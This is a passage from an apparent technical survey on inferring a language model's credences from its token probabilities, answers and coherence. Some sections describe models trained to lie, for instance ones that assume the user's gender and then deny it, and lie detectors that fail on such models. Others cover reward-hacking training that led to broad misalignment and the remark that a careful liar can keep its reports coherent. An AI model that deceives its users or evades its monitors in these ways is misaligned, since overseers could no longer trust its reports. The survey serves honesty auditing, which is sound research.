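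Dixon's main aim is to recover a *posterior*, the probability of each state given the evidence. In the triage example, the separate probability model gives a posterior of 0.60 for urgency. Dixon treats the 0.55 from the language model's phrases as an indirect measurement of that posterior. A forward map takes each posterior to the phrase probabilities it produces. The auditor needs the inverse map, from phrase probabilities back to a posterior, and has to learn it from cases where both are known.

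Missing mass leaves several possible sets of phrase probabilities, and the inverse map turns each one into a possible posterior. Dixon proves that, if the forward map is known and no two posteriors produce the same phrase probabilities,

diameter of the posterior set ≤ 2 × *C* × missing mass

*C* measures the sensitivity of the inverse map. If two sets of phrase probabilities are a distance *d* apart, the posteriors recovered from them are at most *C* × *d* apart. The factor of 2 has the same source as in the four-state example, where moving 0.20 from one state to another changed two entries by 0.20 each. With a missing mass of 0.20 and a *C* of 1.5, the diameter is at most 2 × 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. Dixon measures posteriors on a transformed scale similar to log-odds, so this is not a difference of 60 percentage points. If only one state is unreported, subtraction gives its probability exactly,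 so the missing mass causes no uncertainty.

Dixon calls the resulting set sharp, meaning that the reported probabilities and the missing total can't narrow it further. An auditor who also knows that the service returned the two largest probabilities may be able to narrow it. If the service returns 0.40 and 0.25, the other two states share 0.35, but neither can have more than 0.25. Each must therefore have between 0.10 and 0.25, whereas Dixon's set allows anything from 0 to 0.35.

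### How sensitive the inverse map is

*C* is a simple summary of a more general quantity, the *inverse modulus*:

*ω*(*ε*) = the largest distance between two posteriors whose phrase probabilities differ by at most *ε*

If *ω*(0) is zero, exact phrase probabilities determine the posterior. Approximate probabilities are useful only if *ω*(*ε*) also shrinks towards zero as *ε* does, and in practice *ω*(*ε*) must be small at the level of error the auditor faces.

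Dixon illustrates this with two language channels that report on the log-odds *ξ* that a patient needs urgent care. The probability of an urgent phrase is 1 / (1 + e^(−*aξ*)), where *a* is 1 in the first channel and 0.05 in the second. When the phrase probability moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the recovered log-odds move by 0.04 in the first channel and by 0.80 in the second. Either channel gives the exact log-odds if the phrase probability is known exactly, but the second is twenty times as sensitive to error in that probability. Dixon uses phrase probabilities of 0.60 and 0.61, which give the same twenty-fold ratio, but the second channel could never produce them for log-odds between −2 and 2, the range in the example.

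That ratio compares the two channels at the same phrase probability, whereas the inverse modulus takes the worst case over the whole range. For log-odds between −2 and 2 and an error of 0.01, the inverse modulus is about 0.09 for the first channel and 0.80 for the second. The first channel's worst case occurs near the ends of the range, where its curve flattens.

A channel can also lose information completely. If the phrases reflected only the strength of the evidence and not its direction, log-odds of 0.8 and −0.8 would produce the same phrase probabilities, and no inverse map could distinguish them.

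### Combining the sources of error

In practice an auditor has to estimate the forward map from a limited number of cases, and may also have to estimate the phrase probabilities from a limited number of answers. Dixon's *unified recovery region* allows for both of these errors together with missing mass:

1. Find a limit *a* on the error in the estimated forward map, for all posteriors at once.
2. Find a limit *b* on the sampling error in the new record.
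3. List every complete set of phrase probabilities that the record allows.
4. Keep each posterior whose predicted phrase probabilities are within *a* + *b* of at least one set on that list.

If the first limit fails with a probability of at most 2.5 per cent, and so does the second, the region contains the true posterior at least 95 per cent of the time. When both limits hold, its diameter is at most

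*ω*(4*a* + 2*b* + *δ*)

*δ* is the diameter of the list in step 3, which is at most twice the missing mass. The errors allowed in step 4 add up to 2*a* + 2*b* for any two posteriors in the region, and replacing the estimated map with the true one adds another 2*a*. With *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.02 and a missing mass of 0.05, the total is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.18, so if *C* = 1.5, the region's diameter is at most 0.27. More than half of that comes from the missing mass, so collecting more answers would help only a little.

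Dixon tested these results in simulations. When the simulated service returned the two largest of four probabilities, the set contained the true probabilities in 400 of 400 runs in every group of simulations. This was guaranteed, because the service reported its numbers exactly and the set includes every possible division of the missing mass, so the diameters are more informative. The mean diameter grew from 0.141 to 0.700 as the unreported states became more important, and it was always twice the missing mass. At 0.700, the two unreported states held 0.35 on average. The top two shared the other 0.65, so the second-largest held at most 0.325 on average, and in some runs the set must have included divisions that would have put an unreported state among the top two.

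The unified region contained the true value in at least 99 per cent of runs for each of 81 combinations of settings, against a target of 95 per cent. But the region can be too wide to be much use. In one case, the unknown quantity could only lie between −0.4 and 0.4, a range of 0.8. With 200 sampled answers and no coarsening, the region was 0.394 wide on average. Reporting the sampled share only as an interval 0.15 wide raised the average width to 0.601, three quarters of the possible range.

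### A test on two language models

Dixon also applied the inverse map to GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, using 520 invented financial scenarios. Each scenario described evidence such as company earnings and credit conditions, and each model had to choose a code for a favourable market, a weakening one or severe stress. The reference posterior came from the separate probability model that had generated the evidence. Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit the inverse map, 180 to check it and set the size of its uncertainty regions, and the remaining 100 to test it.

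| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error before calibration | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Mean error after calibration | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Test scenarios covered by a 90% region | 94 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. Calibration reduced this error by more than three quarters, so the models' token probabilities contained recoverable information about the reference posterior even when they were far from it.

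The models could answer only with one of three codes, and the service returned probabilities for all three that summed to almost 1, so this did not test missing mass. Dixon set the size of the 90 per cent regions from errors on separate scenarios, not with the unified recovery method. The results apply only to these prompts and this kind of evidence.

### Two limits on using these results

The missing mass is easy to calculate when a model must choose from a short list of answers, but it may not be possible to calculate from a top-*k* list for free text. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the service lists alternatives only along the reply it generated. Suppose the first token is "Urgent" with a probability of 0.40, "Routine" with 0.25 and "The" with 0.30. If the reply starts with "Urgent", the auditor can't tell how often replies starting with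 "The" would also have called the case urgent. The auditor can safely count every unseen continuation as missing mass, but the total could then be close to 1.

The other limit is that Dixon's method recovers an independently defined posterior rather than the model's own belief. In one test scenario with mostly good economic news, GPT-4.1-mini gave a probability of 0.97 to a weakening market. The reference posterior gave 0.94 to a favourable market, and calibration moved the model's figure for a favourable market to 0.81. That figure estimates what the evidence supports, but the model may really have believed that the market was weakening. An auditor who took 0.81 as the model's credence could mistake an honest error for a lie.

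An auditor who defines credence as the model's output probability doesn't need the inverse map. In the four-state example, this definition gives credences of 0.55 and 0.25 in the first two states, and between 0 and 0.20 in each of the others. Under any other definition, the auditor would have to fit the map to cases where the model's credence is known independently. The urn test comes closest to providing such cases, but it covers only chances given in the prompt.

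## Yes-or-no answers across many statements

An auditor may want to know what share of a set of statements a model believes, without needing its credence in each one. Yes-or-no answers can bound that share if the auditor allows for answers that don't match the model's beliefs. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) derive such bounds where the hidden state is whether an item has some property, such as whether an online comment is toxic. They use language models' answers to bound the share of items with the property, called the *prevalence* and written *θ*. They don't apply their method to a model's beliefs, which would take validation data that are much harder to get than labelled comments.

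### Why answers alone can't bound the prevalence

Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 comments toxic. If every label is right, the prevalence of toxic comments is 0.60. But the model might label 60 per cent of toxic comments and 60 per cent of harmless ones toxic, in which case the labels are unrelated to toxicity and the prevalence could be anything from 0 to 1.

A more detailed record has the same problem. Let *p*(*u*) be the share of all comments that get the answers *u*, and let *q*₁(*u*) and *q*₀(*u*) be the shares among toxic and harmless comments. Then

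*p*(*u*) = *θ* × *q*₁(*u*) + (1 − *θ*) × *q*₀(*u*)

If *q*₁ and *q*₀ both equal *p*, this holds for every *θ*, however many prompts or models the auditor uses. Without further assumptions, a method whose confidence intervals contain the true prevalence at least 95 per cent of the time must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues consider several versions of the assumption that toxic comments draw more "toxic" labels than harmless ones. The assumption seems safe, but none of these versions narrows the range. Each requires only that toxic comments draw at least as many such labels, so the two groups could draw exactly the same number. Ruling out exact equality wouldn't help, because the difference could still be arbitrarily small.

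Researchers often get a single answer by assuming more about the errors. If several models make their mistakes independently, researchers can work out both the error rates and the prevalence from how the models agree. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does something similar with repeated answers from one model, by assuming a particular mathematical form for the number of positive answers an item gets. But independence is hard to defend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. Chen and colleagues therefore allow the errors to be related in any way.

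### Bounds from calibration constants

The bounds rely on *calibration constants*, which are lower limits on how often the answers are right, established on outside data. The model labels at least a share *a* of toxic comments "toxic" and at least a share *b* of harmless comments "harmless". Let *w* be the share of all comments that the model labels toxic.

The upper bound follows from the toxic comments alone. They make up a share *θ* of the total, and the model labels at least a fraction *a* of them toxic, so they contribute at least *aθ* to *w*. Hence *aθ* ≤ *w*, and *θ* is at most *w*/*a*.

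For the lower bound, ask how large *w* could be. The model might label every toxic comment correctly, which contributes *θ*, and it mislabels at most 1 − *b* of the harmless ones:

*w* ≤ *θ* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the lower bound, and cutting both bounds off at 0 and 1 gives

max(0, (*w* + *b* − 1) / *b*) ≤ *θ* ≤ min(1, *w* / *a*)

If the model labels 60 per cent of comments toxic, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, the prevalence is between 0.56 and 0.75. These bounds are sharp because both values are possible. The prevalence is 0.56 if the model catches every toxic comment but mislabels a tenth of the harmless ones, and 0.75 if it never mislabels a harmless comment but misses a fifth of the toxic ones.

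An older formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, gives a single number from the same inputs:

*θ* = (*w* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here it gives 0.71. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for models that grade other models' answers. It treats *a* and *b* as the actual accuracy rates, or estimates of them, whereas the bounds only require the model's accuracy rates to be at least *a* and *b*.

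An auditor can also calibrate a pattern of answers. Suppose two trusted models agree in flagging 40 per cent of the comments, and validation shows that at least 90 per cent of comments flagged by both are toxic. The prevalence of toxic comments is then at least 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A figure like the 90 per cent is riskier to reuse, because the share of flagged comments that are toxic falls when toxic comments become rarer, even if the models' error rates stay the same.

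### Using the whole distribution of scores

When a model answers several times about each item, the auditor can score the item by its share of "yes" answers. The constant *a* is then a lower limit on the average score of items that have the property, and *b* is a lower limit on the average share of "no" answers for items that don't.

Chen and colleagues simulated five answers per item with a true prevalence of 0.65:

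| "Yes" answers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items (%) | 11.8 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |

The average score is 0.568. With *a* and *b* both at 0.70, the formula gives a prevalence between 0.383 and 0.812, but the table rules out both ends. At a prevalence of 0.812, every "yes" answer would have to come from items with the property. The other 18.8 per cent of items would then have no "yes" answers, but only 11.8 per cent of items have none. At a prevalence of 0.383, every item with the property would have to score five out of five, but only 20.7 per cent of items do.

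To find the sharp bounds, rank the items by score and take the top share *t*. Let *W*⁺(*t*) be the amount these items contribute to the average score, which is the most that any group of that size could contribute. A prevalence *θ* is possible only if

*W*⁺(*θ*) ≥ *aθ* and *W*⁺(*θ*) ≥ *w* − (1 − *b*)(1 − *θ*)

The first condition requires some group of size *θ* to have an average score of at least *a*. The second requires that such a group can account for enough of the "yes" answers to keep the average score of the remaining items at or below 1 − *b*. Together they narrow the range by 29 per cent, to 0.479–0.784, and computing it takes only a sort. With weaker constants of 0.60, the range narrows only slightly, from 0.280–0.947 to 0.317–0.947. With a single yes-or-no answer per item, it does not narrow at all, because the average already contains all the information in the distribution.

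### The toxicity study

Chen and colleagues also applied the bounds to 1,000 responses, 650 of which experts had judged toxic. Three models had labelled each response once.

| Model | Share labelled toxic | Right when toxic (*a*) | Right when harmless (*b*) | Bounds on prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.562 | 0.795 | 0.871 | 0.497–0.707 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.483 | 0.662 | 0.849 | 0.391–0.730 |
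| Claude-2 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.156–0.789 |

The true prevalence must lie within all three ranges. Their overlap is 0.497–0.707, which is the range from GPT-4, the most accurate of the three. A fuller calculation using every combination of the three answers gave the same result.

Someone who had stored only the number of "toxic" votes for each response couldn't have calculated these ranges. They would have had to combine the average vote, 0.439, with the average constants, 0.601 and 0.861, which gives a wider range of 0.348–0.731. More than half of the extra width comes from averaging the votes, although Chen and colleagues attribute all of it to losing track of which model gave which answer. Applying their own ranking method to the distribution of the vote counts, which averaging discards, raises the lower limit to about 0.45.

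The constants are estimates from 650 toxic and 350 harmless responses. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues replaced all six with lower confidence limits that all hold at once at least 95 per cent of the time. For GPT-4, the constants fell to 0.755 and 0.823, and the range widened to 0.468–0.744. The wider range still doesn't account for sampling error in the share of responses that GPT-4 labelled toxic. The true value of 0.650 necessarily lies inside every range because the constants came from the same 1,000 responses. The study therefore measures how wide the bounds are but doesn't test whether they would hold on new data.

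Auditors have good reason to store each model's full answers rather than only the vote counts. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo alone flagged 25 per cent of the responses, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 alone flagged 1 per cent. Both patterns count as two votes, although only the first includes the most accurate model. For a larger training set of 28,194 responses, only the vote counts had survived, and the bounds were 0.554 to 1. When several models each answer several versions of a question, the auditor should also record which version each answer belongs to, since agreement between two reliable models on the same wording may be informative. If the wordings are interchangeable, the auditor can discard their order without losing information.

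### The minimum-tolerance test

Assumptions about error rates sometimes conflict with the answers themselves. The *minimum-tolerance test* looks through all the answer distributions that the assumptions allow, at any prevalence, and finds the one closest to the observed distribution. The minimum tolerance, *Δ**, is the largest remaining gap in any one category of answers. If the assumptions are right, only sampling error can produce a gap, so the test rejects them at significance level *α* when

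*Δ** > √( log(2*K*/*α*) / (2*N*) )

where *K* is the number of categories and *N* the number of items.

The training set provides an example that Chen and colleagues don't work out. The example assumes that toxic and harmless responses drew votes there in the same proportions as among the 1,000 validation responses, where 26.2 per cent of toxic responses and 4.3 per cent of harmless ones got all three votes. Even if every training response were toxic, only 26.2 per cent should have three votes, but 44.4 per cent do. The minimum tolerance across the four possible vote counts is about 0.21, well above the limit of 0.01 for a 5 per cent test. The validation proportions are uncertain by a few hundredths at most, which is too little to explain the gap, so the assumption fails badly.

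The range of 0.554–1 requires only the weaker assumption that the models were on average at least as accurate on the training set as on the validation set, which the test doesn't reject. But the models clearly responded differently to the two sets, which is a reason to be careful about applying any of the constants from one set to the other.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the constants are right. When each item has just one yes-or-no answer, any constants will pass, because perfectly accurate answers would satisfy them and could produce any share of "yes". Constants can fail once there is a second report on the same items. Suppose one model labels 80 per cent of items toxic with a *b* of 0.9, so the prevalence is at least 0.78, and another labels 30 per cent toxic with an *a* of 0.8, so the prevalence is at most 0.375. At least one of those constants must be wrong, unless sampling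 error explains the gap.

### From toxic comments to beliefs

The method applies to beliefs if the hidden state is "the model believes this statement", where belief means a credence above 0.5. *θ* is then the share of statements the model believes. The constant *a* is a lower limit on how often a report is "yes" when the model believes the statement, and *b* is a lower limit on how often it is "no" when the model doesn't. The formulas stay the same. Their main limitation for an auditor is still that they bound the share of statements the model believes without identifying which ones it believes.

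The reports now have to be evidence about one particular model. GPT-4's opinion of a comment helps show whether the comment is toxic, but it is weak evidence of what another model believes. Instead of several models, the auditor would use several methods on the same model, such as a direct question, a probe and a judge that reads the model's written reasoning. The lesson about storage still applies, because recording which method gave each answer lets the auditor use separate constants for each method.

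Finding *a* and *b* is the hard part, because the auditor needs statements for which there is independent evidence of what the model believes. Labelling statements true or false isn't enough, because an accurate report of a false belief would count as an error.

### Models with known beliefs

Ordinary facts are the easiest source of statements. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, taking the correct answers as evidence of what it believed. They then prompted the model to lie about those questions. Smith and colleagues warn that such a prompt may change the model's belief as well as its answer. Trivia also covers only settled facts, while an auditor will often care about statements on which the model's belief is in doubt.

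Researchers can instead train a belief into a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. Most of the beliefs also survived instructions to doubt them and a debate with another model. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It's unclear which label such a statement should get.

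Twenty-four claims are also too few for a strong constant. Even if a report were right about all 24, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on its accuracy would be only 0.88. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide 10,280 false facts, each paired with a true counterpart. A model that believes the false version should reject the true one, so the pairs could supply both *a* and *b*. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to treat whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions about facts it hadn't trained on, Qwen3-8B acted on the fact without mentioning the tag at a rate of 0.09 before training and 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts.

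The result was much weaker for the larger Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on the tagged fact about 90 per cent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases, so it was mostly following the tag. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it does. They also added a training stage that penalised any mention of the tag, and they acknowledge that this may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes.

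The most useful validation models for an auditor interested in honesty are those whose answers contradict their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Such a model may have learned only a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model can do this without having any view about what Alice will come to think.

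Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own. Some, for example, assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The belief appears in the model's written reasoning. To check that the belief generalised beyond the training examples, they gave the models new tasks in which it mattered only indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where the verb ending can depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 27B behaved as the belief predicts in 60 per cent of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78 per cent. Even a model that held the belief firmly wouldn't reach 100 per cent, because many tasks had acceptable answers that didn't depend on it.

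*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trains models towards one of six beliefs and compares their choices on items outside the trained set before and after training. This comparison lets an auditor see whether a report changes when the belief is supposed to have changed.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give a reason to distrust even a belief that passes behavioural tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view consistently, even when challenged. But when later training taught it to reward hack, it became broadly misaligned, as if it still regarded hacking as bad behaviour. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for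 models that had never seen the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during the later training did prevent the broad misalignment. How a model generalises from later training isn't a clean test of belief, because the documents may have changed the model's opinion and also strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment. But training on documents did steer later behaviour as intended when it created a new association instead of overriding an old one. Together with the inverse-cube example, this suggests that auditors should prefer validation beliefs that don't contradict what the model already knew.

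### Which labelling errors matter

Wrong labels in a validation set don't always invalidate the bounds. Suppose 14 per cent of the statements labelled "believed" are not believed. Suppose also that a probe flags 90 per cent of believed statements and 10 per cent of the rest. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the probe's errors, the probe will flag about 79 per cent of the statements labelled "believed". The auditor would then set *a* at 0.79 instead of 0.90, which makes the bounds wider than necessary, but they still contain the true share.

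Errors shared by the labels and the report are more dangerous, because they make the report look more accurate than it is. Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the written reasoning showed the belief, and found that a judge reading that reasoning was the best of their four lie detectors, which they attribute partly to the selection. A constant measured this way could be far too high for a model that doesn't write its beliefs down, and the resulting bounds could exclude the true share. The labels should therefore come from a different kind of evidence than the report being calibrated. Cooney and colleagues note that some circularity is unavoidable, since showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

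### Do the error rates hold for other models?

The constants are useful only if they hold for the model under audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such an assumption can fail badly for judges that mark answers right or wrong. It scores judges by *a* + *b* − 1, using the actual accuracy rates, where 0 means the verdicts carry no information and 1 means they are perfect. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.382 when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.094 when marking answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics the two scores were closer, at 0.516 and 0.397. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

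*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that collecting more validation data doesn't solve this, because the auditor still has to assume that the error rates apply to the target.

Fiedler's judges assessed correctness, but Cooney and colleagues found a similar failure with lie detectors. They scored each detector by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance. Three detectors using activations or token probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 trained models. The detectors had been trained separately for each model, so even constants estimated on the audited model may not hold if the validation lies are of a different kind from the lies to be detected.

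The reasons for the drop differed. Two of the detectors also did poorly when a prompt, not training, produced the gender-hiding behaviour, so they seem unable to handle that sort of lie. The third scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it. Badly placed cut-offs may also explain some of the loss, since a measure that ignores the cut-off fell less, from 0.87–0.93 to 0.62–0.75. A new cut-off might recover part of the accuracy, but an auditor can't assume this in advance, because the constants are specific to a detector with a particular cut-off.

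Bounds handle this better than a single corrected number, because the constants only need to be low enough. Suppose a probe flags 30 per cent of statements as believed. If *a* and *b* are both set to 0.85, their average over several validation models, the share of statements believed is between 18 and 35 per cent. If the auditor instead uses the lowest values found in any of those models, 0.6 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, the range widens to between 0 and 50 per cent. The wider range is correct as long as the audited model is no harder to read than the worst validation model. That is still an assumption, but a weaker one.

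The auditor can also work backwards from the conclusion. If the probe flags 30 per cent of statements and catches more than 60 per cent of the model's beliefs, the model believes fewer than half of the statements, whatever the value of *b*. The auditor can then report how many validation models the probe passes this 60 per cent threshold on, and by what margin.

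## Combining reports through the rules of probability

Suppose a model reports that a bridge is "likely" to open on schedule, meaning a credence of 0.60 to 0.90. It separately reports about a 10 per cent chance that the bridge won't open on schedule, meaning 0.05 to 0.15. If the two credences add up to 1, the second report puts the credence in an on-time opening between 0.85 and 0.95. Only credences from 0.85 to 0.90 fit both reports, a narrower range than either report allows alone.

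This step assumes that the model's credences are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. Credences are coherent if a single assignment of probabilities to the possible states of the world could produce all of them, whether or not they are accurate.

### Bounds for "A and B"

Coherence can also bound the credence in a statement that the auditor never asked about. If *a* and *b* are the credences in A and in B, the Boole–Fréchet bounds are

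max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ credence in "A and B" ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

If statement A has probability *a* and statement B has probability *b*, the probability that both are true is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, because "A and B" can't be more probable than A or B alone. The probability that at least one of the statements is false is at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*), so the probability that both are true is at least *a* + *b* − 1.

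If the reports put the credence in A between 0.6 and 0.8 and the credence in B between 0.7 and 0.9, the credence in "A and B" is between 0.3 and 0.8. The lower bound is the sum of the two lowest values minus 1 (0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3), and the upper bound is the smaller of the two highest values. These bounds are sharp. Multiplying the credences would give a narrower range of 0.42 to 0.72, but this requires A and B to be independent, and nothing in the two reports supports that.

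### De Finetti's interval and the linear program

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a more general result, which he called the fundamental theorem of probability. As *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) states it, if someone has coherent probabilities for some events and considers another event, those probabilities either fix the new event's probability exactly or allow it to coherently take any value in a closed interval. De Finetti didn't say how to choose a value within the interval.

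*Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions* (2017) finds the two ends of the interval by linear programming. For A and B, the steps are:

1. List the ways the statements could turn out: both true, only A true, only B true, or neither.
2. Give these four cases unknown probabilities *q*₁ to *q*₄, none of them negative, that add up to 1.
3. Write each report as a limit on a sum: 0.6 ≤ *q*₁ + *q*₂ ≤ 0.8 for A, and 0.7 ≤ *q*₁ + *q*₃ ≤ 0.9 for B.
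4. Find the smallest and largest possible values of *q*₁, the probability that both are true.

The smallest value is 0.3, when the four cases have probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0. The largest is 0.8, for example when they have probabilities 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.2. De Finetti's theorem starts from exact probabilities, but the program also accepts intervals. The possible values of *q*₁ still form an interval in that case.

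The program can use reports on any number of statements, but each added statement can double the number of cases. Twenty unrelated statements have over a million cases, so an auditor may have to work with small groups of statements.

*Probability propagation rules for Aristotelian syllogisms* (2020) extends the theorem to conditional probabilities, which can be very informative. If the model also reports that B is at least 90 per cent probable given A, this adds the constraint *q*₁ ≥ 0.9 × (*q*₁ + *q*₂) to the program and raises the lower bound for "A and B" from 0.3 to 0.54. More precise reports on A and B would help less, since even exact credences of 0.7 and 0.8 would leave a range from 0.5 to 0.7 for "A and B".

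### When the reports conflict

The auditor now asks about "A and B" directly, and the model reports about 20 per cent, meaning 0.15 to 0.25. Given the other two reports, a coherent credence in "A and B" must be at least 0.3. No coherent credences fit all three reports, so the identified set is empty.

To measure the size of the conflict, the auditor can extend every interval by the same amount *t* at both ends until some coherent credences fit:

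(0.6 − *t*) + (0.7 − *t*) − 1 ≤ 0.25 + *t*

This requires *t* to be at least 0.05/3, or about 0.017. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) has a related measure, the smallest change that makes a set of stated probabilities consistent, where each probability can move by a different amount. In the example, the changes must total 0.05, but the auditor can divide them in any way. Lowering the bottom of A's interval to 0.55, lowering the bottom of B's to 0.65, or raising the top of the third interval to 0.30 would each be enough, so the computation can't identify the faulty report.

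With *t* at its minimum, only one set of credences fits: 0.583 for A, 0.683 for B and 0.267 for "A and B". This precision comes entirely from stopping as soon as the conflict disappears, so it isn't true point identification. *Exploiting Uncertainty for Querying Inconsistent Description Logics Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes a method by Potyka and Thimm for drawing conclusions from the probability distributions that violate an inconsistent set of statements least. An auditor could use it to get a best estimate of the model's credences, but not bounds on them, since the actual errors may be larger than the smallest ones that would explain the conflict.

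### What an empty set can mean

The intervals may be wrong. If the model rounds to the nearest 20 per cent in this part of the scale, its "20 per cent" covers credences up to 0.30, which is just enough to remove the conflict. The auditor can check this by measuring the reporting rule again.

The credences may be incoherent. The model might really have a credence of 0.65 in A, 0.75 in B and 0.20 in both together. Alternatively, its credences might be coherent within each conversation but change from one conversation to the next.

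The model may also have distorted a report, for instance by saying 20 per cent when its credence in "A and B" is 0.40. If its reports are coherent on neutral statements but not on statements it has a reason to misreport, distortion becomes a more likely explanation for the incoherence, though the model may find those statements harder to judge.

The reasoning behind the reports may also help. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to revise a forecaster's conflicting probabilities after reading the reasoning behind them. This reduced the forecaster's squared error by 9.3 per cent, compared with only 2.8 per cent when the probabilities were made consistent without reading the reasoning. But squared error compares forecasts with what actually happened, and a forecast that was wrong about the world may still have matched the forecaster's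 credence.

Coherence among reports is weak evidence that they are informative or honest. Li, He and Li point out in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) that a system can pass all their coherence checks by assigning a probability of 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each "not this label", even though these reports convey nothing about the item. A system that lies carefully could also keep its reports coherent.

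### Incoherent reports from coherent credences

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that are zero for coherent credences, for example

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

As in people, the size of the error depended on the balance of added and subtracted terms. Sums with equal numbers of each tend to come out near zero, while those with more added terms come out positive. The larger models deviated less, but none was perfectly coherent.

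Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation in which the underlying credences are coherent. In the *Bayesian Sampler* model, a judge draws a few samples from a coherent credence and combines them with a prior centred on 0.5, which pulls the average report towards 0.5. Suppose the average report of a credence *θ* is 0.8*θ* + 0.1. Credences of 0.5 in A, 0.2 in "B but not A" and 0.7 in "A or B" then become reports of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The first two reports should add up to the third, but their sum exceeds it by 0.10. An auditor who knew the strength of the pull could include it in the reporting rule and recover the credences.

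Zhu and Yan (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for coherent probabilities in models' embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text. The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the ones the models reported, but some of this coherence is built in because the method imposes the rules of probability as it learns. The recovered values were also close to the true probabilities, which is better evidence for the method.

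A pull towards one half can't explain every violation. The reports for a statement and its negation would still add up to 1, but later studies found large errors in those pairs.

### Consistency checks on forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models' forecasts of future events against ten rules, including the Boole–Fréchet bounds. They treated a model's probabilities as betting prices and measured how much profit a bettor could guarantee from inconsistencies. A set of answers failed if this profit was at least about what a bettor could guarantee against a model that gives a statement 0.50 and its negation 0.60. Smaller inconsistencies are enough to fail when the probabilities are near 0 and 1, so giving a statement 0.01 and its negation 0.96 also fails.

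OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the "A and B" check on 23 to 24 per cent of question sets and the negation check on 52 to 58 per cent. The lower rate for "A and B" is unsurprising because that check uses an inequality, which allows some errors that the negation check's equation doesn't. The model failed about as often as on negation, 53 to 56 per cent of the time, when the second question merely paraphrased the first. Much of its inconsistency may therefore come from sensitivity to wording rather than a failure to follow the logic of negation.

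Results for later models are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gave most models excellent scores for consistency across the possible outcomes of an event. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated "A and B" as more probable than A in at most 10 per cent of English items. But on questions where the probability should change steadily with a dose, they got the order wrong 28 to 33 per cent of the time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned an 80 per cent chance to Nvidia's share price closing below $150 on some day in 2026, and a higher chance to it closing below $140.

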